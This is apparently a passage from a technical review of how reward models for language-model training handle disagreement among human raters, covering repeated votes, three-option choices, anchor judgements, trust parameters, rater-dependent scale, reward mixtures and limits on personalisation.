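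Some of the inconsistency may come from raters who find the answers equally good but have to pick one. If they choose at random, they contradict themselves half the time when asked again and look careless. In a 70/30 vote, up to 60% of responses could be random choices like these. Researchers can find out how many there are by offering a "no preference" option, but not by collecting repeated votes.

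Saravanan and colleagues simulated three types of question that produced the same pattern of single votes. On the first type, raters were merely inconsistent; on the second, they had lasting differences; and on the third, many had no preference. Single votes classified the questions little better than chance. Repeated votes distinguished the second type from the others but did not reliably separate the first from the third. Only repeated votes combined with a "no preference" option identified all three.

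A precise estimate for a single pair takes many raters. If 64 people voted twice in the 70/30 example, the between-person variance of 0.44 would have a standard error of about 0.1. Averaging over many pairs gives a much better estimate of how consistent raters are in general. Raters who remember and repeat their first vote would make inconsistency look like a lasting preference, as with the habit in the earlier repeated-choice example.

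### One vote per rater, with two answers or three

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that a wide variety of pairs does not make up for the lack of repeated votes when each rater makes only one comparison. If half the raters have the weights β and the other half have the opposite weights, −β, the vote splits 50/50 on every pair, just as it would if all the raters were indifferent.

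A series expansion of the logit rule shows which information is missing:

1 / (1 + exp(−z)) = 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48 + …

All later terms also contain odd powers of z, so for a single attribute the votes depend on the population averages of β, β³, β⁵ and so on. The variance depends on the average of β², which never appears. A researcher who assumes a bell curve with mean m and between-person variance B can still estimate B, because the average of β³ is then m³ + 3mB. But the estimate relies entirely on the assumed shape, and the method fails if m is zero.

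One choice per rater can be enough to tell a divided population from an indifferent one if each rater chooses among three answers. Suppose the answers differ only in their level of detail, with values of −1, 0 and 1. If half the raters have a weight of 2.2 on detail and half have −2.2, only 10% will choose the middle answer. In an indifferent population, a third will choose it.

The economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues gave the general proof in a 2012 paper on the random-coefficient logit, and Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to language models. The proof requires at least three options, weights that are unrelated to which answers a rater sees, and features that vary freely around zero. Extreme weights must also be rare enough for the averages of β, β² and so on to determine the distribution. The theorem assumes that the logit rule is exactly right and that the number of raters is unlimited.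 It recovers the distribution of the weights, each of which is still a product of taste and scale.

Chidambaram and colleagues also show that one person's two-way comparisons determine that person's weights if the comparisons are numerous and varied enough. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) therefore make too strong a claim in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, when they state that rankings of three or more answers are necessary to identify raters' preferences. However, the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, and 28 comparisons cannot determine 2,048 weights.

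They tested the value of a third option on simulated raters with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each rater made one choice. An expectation-maximization algorithm then sorted the raters into types and trained a language model for each. The table gives the share of new choices that the best model for each personality predicted correctly:

| Training method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
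|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Hidden types, two options | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Hidden types, three options | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| True types known | 76% | 77% | 71% |

The third option helped with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the models trained with known types remained. Identification guarantees a correct answer with unlimited data, but a real sample may be too small to come close to it.

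Hidden types of rater matter even to a developer who wants one model for everybody. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when there are two or more types, no method can learn which answer has the higher average reward without information about the raters. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 4. A wins 51.7% of the votes, but B's average reward is higher by 0.5. If everyone instead preferred A by 0.07, A would win the same share of the votes and have the higher average reward. This argument assumes that one person's reward of 4 is comparable with another's reward of 1, which comparisons alone cannot establish.

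### Two anchor judgements

Fang and colleagues represent disagreement by giving each answer a distribution of rewards, with a mean r and a standard deviation s. The probability that a beats b is then

P(a beats b) = Φ([r(a) − r(b)] / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation changes none of these probabilities, and neither does adding a constant to all the means. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute size of either.

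Fang and colleagues prove that two additional judgements about each answer solve the problem. Suppose an answer counts as acceptable if its reward is above 0 and as excellent if it is above 1. If 84% of judgements call it acceptable and 31% call it excellent, then under a normal distribution the first threshold is one standard deviation below the mean and the second is half a standard deviation above it. The thresholds are 1 apart, so the standard deviation is 1/1.5 = 0.67, and the mean is also 0.67. An answer that is acceptable in 69% of judgements and excellent in 50% has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so it is better on average and much more controversial.

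The proof assumes that "acceptable" means the same to every rater. If some raters are stricter than others, their different standards add to s. The model also doesn't record who made each judgement, so s combines differences in values with inconsistency.

In their experiments with real data, Fang and colleagues created the anchor labels from scores given by other reward models or by language models acting as judges. They report better results than competing methods on four data sets with split votes. But each answer received only one score, which determined both labels. The model can therefore learn from the labels how much scores vary among similar answers, which is different from how much people disagree about the same answer.

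### Raters with negative trust

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* gives every rater k a trust parameter α(k), which is a scale that can be negative. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) write the probability as

P(rater k prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(k) · [r(a) − r(b)]))

A trust of zero means that the rater's votes are random, and a negative trust means that they are systematically reversed. The model can then learn from a hostile rater by flipping the votes.

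Hosseini and colleagues prove that the votes determine the rewards and trust parameters only up to a shift in the rewards and a joint rescaling of both. Doubling all the rewards and halving every trust parameter leaves the vote probabilities unchanged. So does multiplying both by −1, although a system trained on the reversed rewards would do the opposite of what was intended. Determining the parameters even to this extent requires that the comparisons connect all the items and that the raters overlap, directly or through other raters, on some of the same pairs.

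The likelihood alone cannot determine the sign. Hosseini and colleagues start with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every rater, so the first step of training follows the majority. In simulations with three reliable raters and one hostile rater who reversed every preference, this method recovered the correct sign in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three hostile ones, it got the sign wrong every time.

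These simulations concern abstract sequences and robot control, where a correct reward exists. When people judge language models' answers, someone who consistently votes against the majority may simply have different values. Applied to the opposite personalities in Chidambaram and colleagues' experiment, the model would classify the larger group as reliable raters and the smaller group as saboteurs.

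### A reward model with rater-dependent scale

Liu, Lu and Sun estimate scale from raters' characteristics instead of giving each rater a separate parameter. Their model follows the generalized multinomial logit in multiplying utility by a scale:

P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x) · [r(a) − r(b)]))

s(x) = x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + …

x lists the rater's characteristics, such as age, education, religion, country and familiarity with language models. The coefficients γ describe how each characteristic affects scale, which Liu and colleagues call rationality. The first characteristic has a fixed coefficient of 1, because otherwise doubling s and halving r would leave the probabilities unchanged.

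The reward r is the same for everyone, so raters can differ only in how closely they follow it. Raters with the same characteristics have the same scale. It can be negative, in which case the model predicts that those raters will prefer the worse answer.

An algorithm estimates the model by alternating between improving the reward with the scale coefficients fixed and improving the scale coefficients with the reward fixed. Each problem has a single best solution, but the joint problem may not, and the proof of convergence requires a starting point close to the true values. In simulations where the model was correct, 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficients about 95% of the time.

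In the PRISM data, the estimated scale was 0.19 higher for raters aged 35 to 44 and 0.28 higher for those aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group. It was 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.08 lower for people unsure whether they had used one directly. Fluency in English added only 0.01. Liu and colleagues take these coefficients as evidence that raters differ in rationality.

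A difference in values could produce the same coefficients, which is the general problem of separating taste from scale. Suppose most raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and a small group gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and friendliness a weight of 0.8. If the two qualities vary independently between answers, each with a variance of 1, the group's choices follow its own values as closely as the majority's choices follow theirs. But measured against the majority's reward, the group would have a scale of about 0.54, which would make people who like friendly answers appear about half as rational as the rest.

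The reported confidence intervals also look too narrow. For raters aged 35 to 44, the interval runs from 0.183 to 0.192, which implies a standard error of 0.0023. The information from a single comparison is at most a quarter of the squared gap between the two answers' rewards. Even if all 42,306 comparisons had come from this age group, a standard error that small would require typical gaps above 4. The two pairs of answers that Liu and colleagues discuss in detail have gaps of 0.02 and 1.55.

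The calculation also leaves out differences between raters with the same characteristics. If an age group had 200 raters whose personal scales had a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the group's average could not fall below 0.5/√200 ≈ 0.035, however many comparisons each rater made. A hierarchical model would include this variation by adding a random term for each rater to s(x).

Liu and colleagues also used their estimates to choose among up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts. Instead of picking the answer with the highest estimated reward, as is usual, they picked the one whose confidence interval had the highest lower limit, which avoids answers whose reward is very uncertain. A separate reward model gave their choices a higher average score than the usual method's in 17 of 20 comparisons. This supports taking estimation noise into account, but both methods used the same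 rater-dependent model, so the result is not evidence that allowing scale to vary improves the reward. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues do not compare the rater-dependent model's predictions of held-out judgements with those of a model in which everyone has the same scale.

### Mixtures of reward functions

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, explain disagreement by different rewards instead. Their model contains K reward functions, and the probability of a vote is a weighted average over them:

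P(a beats b) = Σ w(k) / (1 + exp(−[r(k, a) − r(k, b)]))

The sum is over the reward functions. The weights w(k) add up to 1 and depend on the prompt. For example, a reward for humour might get more weight when the prompt asks for a joke, and a reward for accuracy might get more weight when it asks a medical question.

Suppose one group of raters splits its votes almost evenly on pairs where everyone else agrees. The rater-dependent scale model would attribute the split to carelessness, while a mixture model could attribute it to opposite tastes within the group. Asking the group's members to judge the same pairs again would help distinguish these explanations.

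Shen and colleagues prove that a single reward function has an unavoidable loss when the population is a mixture, and that this loss grows with the variance of the choice probabilities between groups. If two equally large groups choose A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the best shared prediction is 0.5, with an average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual vote) of 0.69. Knowing each rater's group would reduce the loss to 0.33. But without information about who is voting, a mixture model also has to predict 0.5 for this pair. It can only do better than a single reward by using other information about the rater's wishes, or patterns across different pairs that no single reward can reproduce.

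In the experiments, the clue was a description of what the user wanted. Shen and colleagues used two data sets that rate answers on several qualities, HelpSteer2 and RPR. They created separate comparisons for each quality and mixed them together, so an answer that was clearer but less creative than another could win one comparison and lose the next. The model then learned from 50 examples per quality how to adjust the weights to the description. The average accuracies on test comparisons were:

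| Model | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward function | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| Mixture using the prompt and description | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Mixture adjusted with 16 labelled test examples per quality | 78.8% | 89.7% |

The mixture did much better than the single reward when both were trained on RPR, where the single reward had to fit contradictory labels. When Shen and colleagues instead trained both on a large general collection of comparisons and tested them on RPR, the single reward reached 80.0% and the mixture 81.1%.

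These results support the idea that different reward functions can account for contradictory judgements. But the contradictions came from combining different qualities, and the model never uses a rater's identity. One person who values both humour and accuracy could supply labels for two of its reward functions, so the number of functions is weak evidence of how many types of people there are.

### Predicting one person's next judgement

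If differences between raters are real, a personalised reward model should predict a person's later judgements better than a shared one. None of these experiments tests this with real people. Chidambaram et al. and Hosseini et al. simulated raters, Shen et al. measured accuracy for each quality, and Liu et al. fitted scales to demographic profiles. The papers also don't report how often real raters agree with their own earlier judgements of the same pair, so the 0.20 and 0.42 in the example above remain hypothetical.

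Chidambaram and colleagues came closer in a second experiment, which used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate 1,500 people with 32 questions each. Sorting them into types gave an average accuracy of 73.5% across the four countries, compared with 73.0% for one shared model. The gain may be small because of how the people were simulated. If 84% of Mexicans support using the army against drug traffickers, every simulated Mexican supports it with probability 0.84. Real Mexicans are more likely to hold one view consistently. The simulation therefore replaces lasting differences between people in the same country with random variation in each person's answers, which no personalised model can predict.

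Repeated judgements would show how much personalisation could achieve. If A is the rater's own self-agreement rate, averaged over raters, then no model can predict their individual votes with an accuracy above

(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

In the 70/30 example, A is 0.80 and the limit is 89%. A shared model would always predict the majority's choice and be right 70% of the time, so personalisation could add up to 19 percentage points on that pair. If the raters contradicted themselves as often as they contradicted one another, A would be 0.58 and the limit would be 70%, so personalisation could not improve on the shared model.

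How much of this gain is achievable depends on the number of judgements per person and on how many ways people's tastes differ. Suppose tastes vary along K independent dimensions, each weight has a between-person variance of 1, and a typical comparison involves a squared gap of 1/K on each. With a choice probability near 0.73, the noise variance of each weight after t judgements is about 5K/t. The shrinkage multiplier is then roughly t/(t + 5K), which is also the share of the real differences that a hierarchical model would capture:

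| Dimensions of taste | 5 judgements | 28 judgements | 100 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 85% | 95% |
| 10 | 9% | 36% | 67% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 17% |

These figures suggest why 16 labelled examples were enough to adjust a mixture of a few ready-made reward functions, whereas 28 could not determine 2,048 separate weights. Whether a personalised model is more accurate than a shared one depends on how its weights are estimated. With ten dimensions and 28 judgements, a shared model that gives everyone the average weights has a squared error of 1 per weight. Estimating each person's weights separately has an error of about 1.8, so it would be less accurate than the shared model even though the differences between people are real. Hierarchical estimates would have an error of 0.64.
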